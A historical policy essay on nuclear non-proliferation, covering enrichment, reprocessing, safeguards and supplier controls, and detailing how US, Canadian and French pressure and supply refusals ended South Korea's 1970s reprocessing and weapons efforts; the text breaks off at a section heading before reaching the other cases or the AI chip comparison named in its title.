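# Alliance pressure, security guarantees and mutual inspection: how South Korea, Taiwan, Sweden, Argentina and Brazil gave up nuclear weapons programmes, and what could replace AI chip denial

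## Why states start weapons programmes and what can make them stop

Nuclear non-proliferation is the effort to keep nuclear weapons from spreading to states that do not have them. Nine states have them now: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. South Africa built a few and later dismantled them, which brings the number of states that have ever had nuclear weapons to ten. *Hedging Our Bets* (Whitlark and Mehta, 2019) gives the same count, and also lists 32 states that have at some time run a plant able to make the material for a nuclear weapon. At least 22 states have therefore run such a plant without ever building a weapon.

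Between the 1960s and the 1990s, South Korea, Taiwan, Sweden, Argentina and Brazil each worked towards a nuclear weapon, or the ability to build one, and then stopped. Some never wanted to finish a weapon, while others did or at least wanted to be able to. The usual explanation is that an ally pressed them to stop or promised to protect them, or that two rivals agreed to inspect each other's facilities, and that denying them technology hardly mattered. Testing that explanation requires knowing what a state must acquire to build a weapon, who sells it, and what other governments can offer or threaten.

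### The two materials and the plants that make them

A nuclear bomb needs either highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Natural uranium is almost all uranium-238, and only about 0.7 per cent is uranium-235, the isotope that matters for a weapon. The same enrichment plant can raise that share to under 5 per cent for most power reactors or to about 90 per cent for weapons. In *“Peaceful” Nuclear Programs and the Problem of Nuclear Latency*, a paper for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, Carlson found no inherent technical barrier between making reactor fuel and making weapons material, and judged centrifuge plants especially easy to adapt.

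Any reactor that runs on uranium makes some plutonium, but it stays in the used fuel, among waste so radioactive that nobody can handle it without heavy shielding. However many reactors a state has, it cannot use this plutonium in a weapon until it has chemically separated it from the used fuel, a step called reprocessing. Some types of reactor still worry other governments more than others. Reactors that operators can refuel without shutting down, and large "research" reactors, are well suited to making the quality of plutonium that weapon designers prefer, and Carlson names both as what a state would install if it wanted to keep a military option.

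Acquiring an enrichment or reprocessing plant is therefore the decisive step. A state could in principle import or steal fissile material, but past weapons programmes have relied on the ability to produce it at home, and Carlson (2022) still regards the difficulty of developing that ability as a major obstacle to proliferation. Much of the other work towards a weapon is ambiguous when seen piece by piece. A reprocessing plant is large, expensive and hard to explain away, so sellers, allies and inspectors tend to focus on it.

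The size of a country's enrichment plant also determines how quickly it could make the uranium for a weapon. After the 2015 agreement that limited Iran's nuclear programme, Iranian spokesmen talked of eventually building an enrichment plant some 200 times the size the agreement allowed. Carlson estimated that a plant like that would cut the time Iran needed to enrich enough uranium for one weapon from twelve months to as little as two days. Even if inspectors detected the diversion at once, governments would be too slow to respond.

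Carlson thought that a small plant for extracting plutonium, unlike an enrichment plant, would not be a major technical challenge for a state that already had suitable fuel. Refusing to sell a full-size commercial plant may therefore only delay a weapons programme.

### How a civil programme can shelter a military option

Both kinds of plant have civilian uses. Enrichment makes fuel, and reprocessing recovers plutonium and leftover uranium that a power company can, in principle, use again. A government can therefore buy either one openly, under contract, as part of an energy plan. Carlson notes that states seeking a bomb have more often tried to build such plants in secret. However, the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI) observes in *Nuclear latency and the future strategic environment* that a civilian programme may let a country gather much weapons-relevant knowledge without the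 backlash that developing weapons would bring.

A latent programme, such as Yugoslavia's, brings a state close to a nuclear weapon without a decision to build one. According to *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence*, by 1966 Yugoslavia was running reactors and a small reprocessing facility at its research institute in Vinča, outside Belgrade, which gave it the potential to make material for a bomb. In March 1977 a senior general, Ivan Kukoč, let other countries know that Yugoslav industry and research could basically meet the needs of the armed forces, but Yugoslavia did not go on to build a bomb.

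Scholars disagree about where latency begins. Whitlark and Mehta require an operating enrichment or reprocessing plant. Pilat, in *Report of a Workshop on Nuclear Latency*, also includes expertise, tacit knowledge and resources. A state that has signed for a reprocessing plant but not yet received it has no latency under the narrow definition and possibly a great deal under the broad one. This matters because several of the disputes of the 1970s concerned plants that existed only as contracts.

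It is harder still to tell what a latent programme is for. Germany, the Netherlands and Japan all enrich uranium, and RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, classes them as latent states with no intention of building weapons. Carlson uses "hedging" only for a deliberate strategy of being able to build a weapon within a short time, from several weeks to a few years. From outside, hedging can look the same as latency without any intention of building weapons. He warns that sometimes the only visible sign of hedging is an enrichment or reprocessing project with no clear civilian purpose. This test is less reliable than it sounds, because a government that plans to build twenty reactors can always cite a civilian purpose.

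### Atoms for Peace, the treaty, the inspectors and the suppliers

The United States chose to spread much of the world's nuclear equipment. President Eisenhower launched the Atoms for Peace programme in a speech to the United Nations in December 1953, offering other countries nuclear technology in return for a promise to use it peacefully. Choi and Lee (2024) recount in *The Falling-Out of Nuclear Suppliers* that doubts about this bargain had surfaced by 1955. But the United States did attach controls. Under its 1956 agreement with South Korea, it supplied six kilograms of low-enriched uranium for teaching reactors, kept control of the leftover fuel, and barred the Koreans from enriching or reprocessing with American materials or facilities without its consent.

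Eisenhower's speech also led to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which opened in Vienna in 1957. Its safeguards use accounting and inspection to try to detect the diversion of nuclear material to weapons. Inspectors compare a plant's records with what the government has reported, measure the material, take samples, and install seals and cameras. The IAEA fairly describes safeguards in its overview as an early warning mechanism, because they can raise an alarm but somebody else has to respond.

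By the 1960s American officials had concluded that agreements with one country at a time would not hold, and they worked with the Soviet Union on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and came into force in 1970. Its non-nuclear members give up nuclear weapons and accept IAEA safeguards, the five states that had tested before 1967 commit to pursue disarmament, and all members keep a right to peaceful nuclear energy. The treaty has 191 parties, but India, Israel and Pakistan never joined. AP reported in *Conference at UN to review nuclear nonproliferation treaty fails to reach agreement* (2026) that the review conference of May 2026 was the third in a row to end without agreement. Carlson also notes that the drafters never defined "peaceful", so Iran has been able to claim that any step in making nuclear fuel, including enrichment, falls within its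 rights.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) widened what inspectors could see. Outside the treaty, safeguards cover only particular items, such as one imported reactor and its fuel, and a government's other facilities can go uninspected. A non-nuclear member of the NPT has to put all its nuclear material under a comprehensive agreement. Even under these agreements, for most of the Cold War inspectors checked what a government had declared and had little practical means of finding what it had not. The IAEA adopted a remedy only in 1997, with an Additional Protocol that gives inspectors wider rights of access.

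Inspection is only a partial remedy. For 2024, the IAEA concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use in 75 of the 190 states where it applied safeguards. For most of the others, it could confirm this only for the material they had declared. Inspection also depends on access. Iran is a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty but, according to AP, had not let inspectors into the sites that American aircraft bombed in June 2025.

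The Nuclear Suppliers Group is made up of exporting states that agree on what nuclear goods they will sell and on what conditions. It grew out of meetings that began in London in 1975, after India's 1974 nuclear test, which also led the United States to tighten its policy. The group's guidelines call for safeguards on exports and particular restraint in selling enrichment and reprocessing technology, but they are not legally binding, and each member applies them through its own licensing.

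### Working on supply, working on demand

Supply denial means trying to stop a programme by refusing the equipment, material or knowledge it needs. After several years of helping China, Moscow withdrew its nuclear specialists in 1960, but China still tested a bomb in 1964. The 1956 agreement with South Korea contained a milder form of denial, in which the supplier delivers but keeps a veto over what the buyer does next. Both forms work only while every capable seller refuses, and only against a state that cannot manage on its own.

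A demand-side lever is anything that changes whether a state wants the weapon: a threat, protection, a payment, or trust in a rival. An inducement is a demand-side lever that offers a benefit, such as credit, fuel, technology or protection, in return for restraint. During the NPT negotiations, for example, West Germany, Italy and Japan were all advanced enough to be plausible nuclear powers, and American promises to defend them were essential in persuading them to accept non-nuclear status. In the late 1960s, India also asked the nuclear powers for explicit protection against a Chinese nuclear threat. They refused, which was one of India's reasons for staying outside the treaty.

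A policy meant to stop a weapons programme has to change the state's motive. Carlson mentions prestige, influence over other states and the need for a military deterrent, and treats a state's surroundings as the main indicator of whether it will want weapons. By his count, six states had breached their safeguards obligations by 2015, and four of them were in or closely tied to the Middle East. The political scientist Scott Sagan argued that domestic politics and norms can also drive nuclear decisions. *Examining Contending Explanatory Models of Nuclear Proliferation* responds that fear of an enemy underlies both. That is probably the majority view, though a government can want a reprocessing plant for reasons that have as much to do with its atomic energy commission as with its security.

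### Guarantees and assurances, threats and offers

A security guarantee is a stronger state's commitment to defend another. It can take the form of a treaty, troops stationed in the protected state, or a nuclear umbrella, which is a readiness to use the stronger state's nuclear weapons on the other's behalf. A security assurance is a weaker promise to respect a state's security, with no duty to defend that state.

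Diplomats use these terms less strictly. NTI's *Proposed Internationally Legally Binding Negative Security Assurances* follows the usual practice of distinguishing negative assurances, in which nuclear states promise not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against states without them, from positive ones, in which they pledge immediate help, in accordance with the UN Charter, to a victim of nuclear attack or threat. Writers often use "positive assurance" for the American nuclear umbrella as well. This blurs the difference between a general pledge of help and an army already on the border, which matters to a worried defence ministry. Bailey, who uses the term in this broader sense in *Security Assurances*, judged that nuclear umbrellas had been effective against proliferation and that the effect of negative assurances was unclear.

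A security guarantee that lowers one state's wish for a bomb can raise its neighbour's. Bailey describes how North Korea feared and resented the American commitment to South Korea, demanded the removal of any nuclear weapons based there, and secretly began trying to develop its own. But Carlson points out that an alliance, besides reassuring the protected state, puts the protector's officials close enough to see what that state is doing.

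A protector can reassure a weaker state by strengthening its guarantee, or put pressure on it by threatening to withdraw protection. The threat gives the weaker state a strong reason to stop its weapons programme, since a small arsenal is unlikely to make up for losing a superpower's protection. But it also confirms the fear of abandonment that tends to start these programmes. If the weaker state carries on anyway, the protector must either back down or leave, and once it has left it has nothing more to threaten with.

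An offer to strengthen the guarantee, with more troops, firmer wording or a public statement by the protector's president, reduces the ally's fear. But it also ties the protector more closely to its ally's wars, and it may teach other governments that a reprocessing contract is a good way to get attention. The protector can make the threat and the offer in the same week, and then it can be very hard to tell which of them worked.

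### Five questions for every case

The same five questions apply to each country, and the declassified record answers some of them much better than others.

1. What did the state fear? It might be an invasion, the departure of its protector, or a rival's laboratory. If the fear had already eased before anyone applied a lever, the lever may be getting credit it did not earn.
2. What did others threaten? It matters who made the threat, whether they made it in private, and whether the government on the receiving end had grounds to believe it.
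3. What did others offer? Timing counts here. An inducement that arrives after a government has decided to stop is a reward, and explains nothing about the decision.
4. Who checked? The candidates are the IAEA, an ally with inspectors of its own, a rival under an arrangement for mutual inspection, or nobody.
5. Did suppliers also refuse? If a plant failed to arrive because the exporter would not ship it, then supply denial was at work too, whatever the diplomats were saying to each other.

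## South Korea, 1974 to 1976: the cancelled French reprocessing plant

Park Chung-hee, the general who ruled South Korea from the early 1960s until his assassination in 1979, wanted a nuclear weapon largely because he doubted that the United States would keep protecting him. Hayes and Moon (2011), in *Park Chung Hee, the CIA, and the Bomb*, trace the doubt to January 1968, when North Korean commandos raided the Blue House, his official residence. Days later North Korea seized an American ship, the *Pueblo*, and the United States spent about a year negotiating the crew's release. In 1969 North Korea attacked an American spy plane in international airspace. President Nixon prepared to retaliate but took no military action.

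In 1970 Nixon decided to withdraw an army division, about 20,000 of the 63,000 American troops in South Korea, although South Korean troops were fighting beside the Americans in Vietnam. Park objected strongly, but the 7th Infantry Division left in 1971. *The United States and South Korea's Nuclear Weapons Program, 1974-1976* (Burr 2017), a collection of declassified documents published by the National Security Archive, cites the historian Se Young Jang's finding that the withdrawal was a major catalyst of Park's decision to seek a bomb. Nixon's opening to China in 1971, also made without consulting Park, added to doubts about American protection. In February 1973 Henry Kissinger told the South Korean foreign minister that his country basically needed to build up its own forces and rely on itself.

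In a policy cable now in the Wilson Center's digital archive, American officials attributed the Korean weapons effort partly to reduced confidence in the American security commitment and to Park's wish to depend less on American forces, but they never found a way to remove these motives.

### What Park set out to buy

According to Korean memoirs that Han (2020) draws on in *South Korea and Nuclear Weapons*, South Korea planned to buy CANDU power reactors, which run on natural uranium, and an NRX research reactor from Canada. It would then buy French technology to reprocess the fuel. It chose these suppliers because the 1956 agreement gave the United States a veto over reprocessing.

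According to Choi and Lee, the Koreans first approached two American companies and Mitsubishi of Japan in January 1972, but American opposition ended those efforts. By May they were talking to the French atomic energy commission, the CEA. The two sides exchanged a memorandum of understanding in October 1974, and on 12 April 1975 the Koreans signed a contract for a reprocessing plant with a French engineering firm, Saint-Gobain Techniques Nouvelles (SGN). Burr dates the Franco-Korean agreement to before May 1974, probably because he counts an earlier stage of the negotiations.

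Project 890, a secret programme in the defence ministry's Agency for Defense Development, worked on the weapon itself. The best account of it is a CIA report of June 1978, which Hayes and Moon analyse. One physicist, helped by one technician, had worked on the subject since 1972, and Park authorised a proper weapons-design effort in December 1974. The warhead team had about fifty scientists and technicians by the middle of 1975, and the missile team had more than 250 by the middle of 1976. A third, smaller team worked on chemical warheads. Park made the decision alone after a briefing that the CIA described as non-specific, and nobody in his government wrote a study of the benefits and risks of nuclear weapons for the country.

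### India's test and the American discovery

In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device, using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied with almost no safeguards. South Korea was then negotiating with Canada for a reactor of the same type, the NRX. Canada broke off the talks at American request, and Park lost the simplest source of suitable plutonium before most US officials knew that he had a weapons programme.

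The American embassy in Seoul began to suspect in July 1974 that South Korea had a nuclear weapons programme. Philip Habib, the outgoing ambassador, reported a "visceral feeling" that most senior defence planners wanted to be able to make nuclear weapons eventually. In November a French diplomat confirmed to an American official that France was negotiating to sell reprocessing plants to South Korea and Pakistan. By December the embassy strongly presumed that a weapons programme had started. A State Department report of November 1974 suggested that South Korea could have a weapon by 1980 if it broke its safeguards commitments, while an intelligence study of January 1975 estimated that a weapon and a missile to carry it could take up to ten years. According to the November report, Park had told Korean journalists that he wanted bombs by 1977.

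South Korea had signed the NPT in 1968 but had not ratified it, and Canada made ratification a condition of selling it the CANDU power reactors. Jang, in *Bringing Seoul into the Non-Proliferation Regime*, found that by early March 1975, before the United States applied any serious pressure, the Korean government had agreed to ratify. It did so that spring, so South Korea accepted inspection of all its nuclear material at about the same time as it signed the French contract. Burr suggests that Park may have expected to take the preliminary steps in secret and bluff his way past the inspectors.

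Saigon fell at the end of the same month. On 12 June the *Washington Post* published an interview in which Park said South Korea would have to develop its own nuclear capability if the United States removed its nuclear umbrella. Choi and Lee read this as an attempt to use a young programme to bargain for a firmer guarantee. Park may also have meant it literally, but the United States controlled whether the condition was met.

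### The first demand and three refusals

The most useful American leverage came from Congress. South Korea wanted a second American-built power reactor, Kori-2. The Export-Import Bank, the US government agency that finances exports, had asked Congress to approve $249 million in funding, made up of a $132 million loan and $117 million in credits and guarantees. On 24 June Thomas Rees, chairman of the House subcommittee responsible, wrote to the bank that he would probably find it "most inadvisable" to go ahead unless South Korea promised not to acquire a reprocessing plant under its own exclusive control.

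Kissinger, by then secretary of state, hesitated. He turned down a first proposal in July to ask the Koreans to cancel, and Habib, Vest and Lord, in *Approach to South Korea on Reprocessing*, guessed that he feared putting undue pressure on an already uncertain ally. His own staff at the National Security Council had a better objection. Jan Lodal and David Elliott summarised the proposal for him in a covering memorandum, which the State Department's historians have published under the same title. The United States would warn South Korea that it could lose its reactor loan, ask it not to proceed with the plant, and offer it a share in a regional reprocessing plant for East Asia. Burr reports that Lodal and Elliott complained that none of this dealt with Korea's perceived need for long-term nuclear guarantees, which the United States could not provide. They wrote that the basic incentive to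 build a weapon would remain even if the French sale collapsed.

Kissinger approved the approach in August. Habib, now the assistant secretary for East Asia, and his colleagues thought it had a reasonably good chance of success, because the Koreans had recently given way on the NPT and on an American veto over the reprocessing of American fuel. However, it did not succeed in the next few months.

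Richard Sneider, Habib's successor in Seoul, had recommended a "direct, early, and firm" approach in the spring, but after the first meetings he was much less sure. In a cable to the State Department on 4 September 1975, declassified in 2023, he reported a warning from the deputy prime minister that further pressure would probably lead to a very serious confrontation with Park. Korean officials were so afraid of Park's reaction that they had not yet told him of the American demand. Sneider thought the Koreans were a long way from a weapon, and that the United States could monitor the plant and find other chances to intervene later. He asked to wait for the official reply and then look for a compromise.

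On 8 September the acting foreign minister, Lho Shin-yong, rejected the demand. He told Sneider that the plant was for study and research, that cancelling it would destroy South Korea's credibility with France, and that Japan was doing the same thing and had not even ratified the NPT. The comparison with Japan came up in almost every meeting that autumn, and Sneider admitted that the unequal treatment "clearly sticks in Korea's craw". The Koreans also offered to let American inspectors into the plant. Myron Kratzer, acting head of the State Department's bureau for science and the environment, answered that Washington was worried about having a plutonium plant in South Korea at all, whatever the quality of the safeguards.

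In October the deputy secretary of state, Robert Ingersoll, tried again with the Korean ambassador, Hahm Pyong-choon. Hahm argued that the plant was too small to matter. The Americans replied that in a year of continuous running it could separate 20 kilograms of plutonium, enough for about three bombs of the type dropped on Nagasaki. Hahm conceded that the point was "devastating" and that his government might have to cancel if Washington insisted. But on 23 October, after Park himself had taken part in the decision, Lho told Sneider that cancelling was impossible at this stage.

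### The memorandum of 18 November 1975

In *Korean Reprocessing*, Habib and Lord (1975) asked Kissinger to choose among four options, as talks between France and South Korea appeared to be moving again. Winston Lord was the State Department's director of policy planning.

1. Accept the plant and surround it with special constraints. The United States would have a right of unimpeded access during construction and operation, and would limit how much plutonium the Koreans could separate and keep. The $249 million would go ahead.
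2. Ask Park for a moratorium. In one version, Sneider's own preference, it would last two or three years and the ambassador would hint that Washington understood Korea's interest in a weapons option later. In the other it would last five years, until 1980, with no such hint.
3. Strengthen American opposition and enlist Canada and France to help. Sneider would warn that going ahead meant the withdrawal of the Kori-2 request from Congress, would confirm that the United States would not authorise reprocessing of American-supplied fuel, and would add that future government cooperation on nuclear energy could suffer.
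4. Do all of the third option and also ask France outright to consider cancelling.

Habib and Lord recommended the third option, with the five-year moratorium as a fallback. They judged that the Koreans were partly bluffing and expected the Americans to back down in the end. A moratorium would let Park retreat without losing face, and would probably delay a weapon from the early to the mid-1980s. But Park might accept on condition that Washington raised no objection when the five years were up, and so get full American nuclear cooperation in the meantime and the plant afterwards. Habib and Lord rejected Sneider's version because it came close to condoning a weapons programme, which they thought contrary to the spirit of the NPT and an invitation to blackmail over any future troop withdrawal.

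Kratzer defended the first option. He thought Park might not have decided to build a weapon and might instead be preparing the ability to build one later if needed, a latent programme in the sense used here. If so, he doubted how far the United States could legitimately press a member of the NPT to give up a small plant that was consistent, on its face, with peaceful purposes. The department's intelligence bureau answered that the plant was essential to a weapons capability, whatever Park currently intended. Habib and Lord added the awkward precedent of Israel's reactor at Dimona, which the United States had once arranged to inspect. Israeli restrictions had hampered the inspectors, and the United States eventually gave up.

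According to the memorandum, Sneider was not to threaten to breach existing contracts, such as the fuel supply for the first two Kori reactors, or to end all private American nuclear trade with Korea. The chosen approach also excluded "threats to our political and security relationship", so he could not threaten to withdraw American troops or the nuclear umbrella.

The draft talking points come closer to that line than the summary suggests. Sneider was to tell the Koreans that if others believed South Korea could separate plutonium on its own, this "could seriously affect our political and security relationships". Officials in Washington could defend that as a prediction about Congress and public opinion, but a Korean minister who had watched a US division leave and Saigon fall might well have taken it as a threat.

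Kissinger, travelling with President Ford in China, approved the third option on 2 December. Sneider was to see the prime minister first and go to Park only if necessary. Kissinger put off deciding on the moratorium until he knew the result.

### What Sneider told the Koreans that winter

The cables show the order of events more clearly than what was said. On 6 December, Sneider (1975) reported in *ROK Nuclear Reprocessing* that he would meet the prime minister, and on 10 December he outlined further approaches. The State Department's *ROK Nuclear Reprocessing* (1975), dated 16 December, covers his meeting about the French plant with two Korean officials, Yi Chong-sok and Yun Yong-ku. Sneider's *ROK Nuclear Reprocessing; Canadian Approach* (1975), dated the same day, deals with the parallel Canadian effort and is heavily redacted. The U.S. Embassy in Seoul's *ROK Nuclear Reprocessing* (1976)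 shows that by 5 January 1976 Sneider was confident that the United States could discourage the programme without a confrontation and without a "humiliating loss of face and prestige" for Park.

Sneider probably would not have written that if he had just delivered an ultimatum to Park. But Burr noted in 2017 that records of some key discussions from that winter were still partly or entirely closed, and it remains uncertain what Sneider said to Park in person, or whether he raised the matter with him at all.

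Some later accounts describe stronger pressure than the November memorandum would allow. Hayes and Moon, relying partly on the political scientist Sung Gul Hong, write that the United States threatened to rupture the alliance, and that American officials told senior Blue House and cabinet officials directly that the programme endangered it. The two versions conflict less than they seem to, because Habib and Lord were drafting instructions for one approach about one plant, while Hayes and Moon are explaining why Park suspended the whole weapons programme a year later. They place the threat especially in the period after 1975. The Americans may well have kept the alliance out of the argument in November and raised it in 1976, when they found the programme still running. There is therefore better evidence that an explicit threat to the alliance caused the suspension than that it caused the contract's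 cancellation.

### What the Americans offered

The offers that came with the warnings were mostly about energy. The talking points listed help with making low-enriched fuel, more access to less sensitive nuclear technology, training for Korean scientists, American enrichment and reprocessing services, and support for Korean participation in a regional plant. The last offer was worth little because the Americans wanted any such plant outside Korea, and a Korean official reported that Japan had become less interested. Choi and Lee argue that Park's government was willing to stop in return for compensation and had indicated this before its formal decision, so its long resistance was partly a negotiation over what it would receive.

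The Pentagon made the offer that addressed Park's fear. James Schlesinger, the defense secretary, had spoken publicly in June about using nuclear weapons against North Korea, and he met Park on 27 August. According to Hayes and Moon, the two agreed that Seoul was more exposed to nuclear attack than Pyongyang, and that Korean and American forces could cope with a northern invasion without nuclear weapons. Park personally assured Schlesinger that he would not seek a bomb. How much Schlesinger promised in return is hard to judge, because part of the record was still secret when Burr wrote. That year, American generals in Korea also rewrote the war plan around a short offensive northwards, which impressed Park.

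Hayes and Moon regard these demonstrations of commitment as the primary reason Park backed off in 1976. But reassurance alone did not persuade him to cancel the French plant, since Schlesinger's visit came before the refusals of September and October. Reassurance may still have made cancelling easier to accept once other things had gone wrong.

### Whether suppliers refused too

American pressure is the usual explanation, and Korean documents support it. *Park Sought to Develop Nuclear Weapons* (Yoon, 2008) reports that foreign ministry files released in Seoul show Park dropped the plan in early 1976 because of strong American opposition. But suppliers also repeatedly denied South Korea nuclear technology. American officials blocked its first attempt to buy reprocessing technology in 1972, and Canada withheld the NRX reactor. South Korea also negotiated with Belgium for a small plant to make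 mixed plutonium and uranium fuel, which the CIA thought could have yielded enough plutonium for about one weapon a year. Hayes and Moon describe how Canada and the United States used their financing of power reactors to make South Korea drop that plan too.

By the autumn of 1975 South Korea had confirmed an American veto over reprocessing, and Canada had negotiated another over fuel from Canadian-supplied reactors. Together the vetoes would have left the French plant with almost no fuel it could lawfully process. This is why Habib and Lord were so alarmed by reports that France might also sell South Korea two power reactors. They expected France to let the Koreans use the plant to reprocess fuel from those reactors.

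When Habib and Lord wrote in November, Canada had not yet directly asked South Korea to cancel the French contract. Choi and Lee show that Canada later delayed signing the nuclear cooperation agreement needed for the CANDU sale, and insisted that South Korea cancel the French contract first. South Korea stood to lose a Canadian reactor as well as an American one.

The French state was divided. The CEA and the Gaullists, including Prime Minister Jacques Chirac, wanted nuclear exports. President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing wanted American help with missiles and computers for France's own arsenal, and was willing to see the Korean sale fail. He could not cancel it without a fight at home, so he put off his decision and asked Ford to get the Koreans to withdraw. French officials had already told the Americans that there was little money in reprocessing sales and that they would not object to a cancellation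 if SGN recovered its costs. Meanwhile, the IAEA approved a safeguards agreement for the project in September, and SGN began to assemble its technicians in October.

A meeting in Japan from 10 to 12 December 1975 is central to Choi and Lee's argument. Joo Jae-yang, deputy head of the Korean atomic energy institute, asked SGN's representative why the project was late. He learned that Giscard was withholding authorisation because he doubted that Korea's purposes were peaceful. The Koreans sent fresh assurances but still did not get approval, and they cancelled the project in January 1976. Choi and Lee conclude that the Koreans could defy the Americans in September and October 1975 because the CEA stood by the contract, and that they gave way when it became clear that France would not deliver.

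This fits the dates well, and it helps explain why the Koreans refused in September even though the Kori-2 loan was already under threat. The pressure account does not fully explain that refusal. But the new American approach under the November memorandum began in the same week as Joo's meeting in Japan, and the Canadian pressure came at about that time too, so the order of events cannot distinguish the two explanations. The Americans were also partly responsible for Giscard's doubts. Under the approach that Kissinger approved, they were to tell the French that the United States had firmly concluded that Korea had a covert weapons programme, and to stress the importance of not implementing the contract early, which Giscard then delayed.

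Kissinger seems to have seen stopping the plant as a joint effort. According to History News Network's *Canada, France, U.S. Cooperated to Halt Seoul's Nuclear Ambitions*, he agreed with the Canadian foreign minister, Allan MacEachen, that the allies had dealt a "knockout blow". Kwanghoon Han's *The Failed Plan*, which examines which American policies worked, also points to the approaches to Canada and France.

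Supply denial therefore did play a part in South Korea. Habib and Lord had written in November that American leverage shrank wherever the Koreans had another supplier. Most plausibly, threats and offers gave Park reasons to cancel but were not enough while he still expected the plant to arrive. He stopped expecting it because of a refusal that the Americans had worked to obtain from a French president who wanted something from them. If the CEA had won the argument in Paris, South Korea might well have got its plant and lost its reactor loan.

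### The end of Project 890

Teams at the defence agency kept working on the weapons programme after the contract was cancelled. They also met American resistance over missile technology, and had to agree to limit the range of their missiles to 180 kilometres. Korean and American officials met in February and June 1976 to discuss more civil nuclear help, but no talks on revising the cooperation agreement followed.

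On 18 August 1976 North Korean soldiers killed two American officers in a dispute over a tree at Panmunjom, inside the demilitarised zone. The United States sent warships to the coast and B-52 bombers on daily practice runs, and American troops removed the tree. The response was larger than Park had expected. Early that year the American military had also directly delivered a threat to cut off support for the Korean nuclear power programme. Hayes and Moon think that the response at Panmunjom persuaded Park of American resolve and, together with the earlier threat, led him to suspend Project 890 in December.

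CIA analysts concluded in 1978 that the defence agency's poor performance and the lack of any immediate need for a weapon had "strongly conditioned" Park's willingness to stop. The warhead team had squabbled, shown what the CIA called technical incompetence, and made little apparent progress in two years of work. To win a larger budget, the defence agency had exaggerated its abilities, and Park was poorly placed to notice because he refused to delegate oversight. The programme he was giving up by the end of 1976 also had no source of plutonium. He suspended the missile work as well, but allowed it to start again in September 1977, after President Carter had ordered a further withdrawal of American troops.

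## South Korea since 1977: a guarantee weakened, restored and questioned again

Park Chung-hee suspended Project 890 a month before Jimmy Carter became US president. If South Korean restraint depended on the strength of American protection, Park should have moved back towards a bomb as Carter cut that protection, and his successor should have moved away again once Ronald Reagan restored it. Both happened to some degree. But other governments also kept refusing South Korea the means to separate plutonium, so it would have looked restrained even if it still wanted a bomb.

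### Carter's withdrawal plan

On 26 January 1977, six days after his inauguration, Carter ordered an immediate plan for taking American nuclear weapons out of South Korea. He also wanted to bring home the 2nd Infantry Division, which had stayed when the 7th left in 1971. The order is recorded in a note of a telephone conversation with Harold Brown, the defense secretary. *Park Chung Hee, the US-ROK Strategic Relationship, and the Bomb* (2011) attributes the note to Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser. Three days later Brzezinski issued Presidential Review Memorandum 13, which commissioned a review of policy towards South Korea, including its nuclear intentions and its efforts to get missile technology. Carter had thus set the direction before his officials studied whether a withdrawal might revive South Korea's weapons programme. On 9 March he told a news conference that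 he would remove the weapons and the troops over five years.

Eisenhower had sent the nuclear weapons in 1958 without notifying the South Korean president, and according to Han the Americans never disclosed how many there were or where they kept them. Even so, the weapons were the most tangible sign that the United States might use nuclear weapons to defend South Korea.

In May 1977 the South Korean press began publishing speeches, made or approved by officials, about acquiring nuclear weapons or at least the option to do so. CIA analysts, whose reports Hayes and Moon drew on, thought the government wanted to reassure its own public and make Carter reconsider. They found no sign that ministers were seriously debating a bomb or had started new secret research. Park had made a similar public threat in 1975, but by 1977 he no longer had a French contract to back it up.

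The CIA still took the risk seriously. In a memorandum of August 1977, its analysts predicted that Seoul would read a complete removal as a sign that the United States did not intend to use nuclear weapons in a future Korean war. They expected this to strengthen Park's determination to rely on his own forces. They also noted that an open quarrel over nuclear weapons could deprive South Korea of American credit for arms purchases and speed the departure of the remaining troops.

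In September 1977 the first 1,000 American soldiers left, and Park's government allowed the Agency for Defense Development to resume work on a longer-range missile. The agency was converting the American Nike Hercules missile into a weapon that could reach well into North Korea. It began test-firing the converted missile in April 1978, and Han records a successful test of the Baekgom, or White Bear, that September.

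The engineers had their own reasons for the restart, although its timing suggests that the withdrawal caused it. The CIA thought they staged the April tests to convince Park, rightly or wrongly, that they could build a long-range missile. They wanted his approval for one with a range of 300 to 500 kilometres, to be ready in about 1985. Han dates the American limit of 180 kilometres to the aftermath of the September test, so the two governments may have confirmed then a limit that the engineers had already conceded by 1976. It remained in force until 1999.

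### What the CIA found in June 1978

The CIA's report of June 1978 is the best evidence of what Park's government did, as opposed to what it allowed people to say. After what they called a careful search of all available information, the analysts reported no evidence of five things:

- current work on nuclear weapons design
- attempts to acquire the means to enrich uranium
- current activity aimed at acquiring a reprocessing plant
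- stockpiling of fissile material
- work on making a weapon.

They did find work that kept the nuclear option open. The former warhead designers had moved to conventional high explosives, which the analysts thought would be useful if the nuclear programme resumed, and the missile engineers were busy. South Korea had also bought laser systems that suggested it was starting a small effort to enrich uranium, which is hard to reconcile with the second finding. Hayes and Moon note that the Koreans showed no interest in the enrichment methods that commercial fuel plants use, and infer a possible weapons motive. Their inference is reasonable, though a laboratory may buy lasers for many purposes.

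Many of the planners, especially in the defence agency, believed that self-defence might eventually require nuclear weapons. Some in Park's office noted that the United States had kept sending military aid to Israel while suspecting it of building a bomb, and concluded that Washington would one day tolerate a Korean bomb too. Other officials had begun to oppose the programme in late 1975, chiefly because it endangered the alliance. The CIA listed the foreign ministry, the Economic Planning Board and the electricity company among the opponents. It also listed O Won-chol, Park's secretary for heavy industry, but Hayes and Moon report that other historians place him among the programme's protectors.

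Even the enthusiasts still had no fissile material. The atomic energy institute, KAERI, could not buy a reprocessing plant abroad, so it would have had to build one. The United States and Canada still had vetoes over the fuel, and inspectors would probably have noticed even a few missing fuel assemblies. In 1977, at American insistence, the government restricted its new fuel institute to testing used fuel rods. Han reports suspicions that the institute was nevertheless studying reprocessing and enrichment, and credits American and IAEA monitoring with ensuring that nothing came of it.

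This weakens the test considerably. When the guarantee weakened in 1977, South Korea resumed the missile work, which it could do largely by itself, but not the work that depended on foreign sellers. Park may still have valued the alliance too much to try, or he may have seen no prospect of success.

The analysts thought South Korea's confidence in the American commitment and how close a North Korean attack seemed would matter most, followed by the modernisation of its conventional forces. Between 1978 and 1980 the government would have to decide whether to produce the missile and what to do with its trained nuclear researchers. The analysts expected South Koreans to keep doubting that the United States would use nuclear weapons to defend them, even if Carter kept the troops in place.

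### The combined command and the end of the withdrawal

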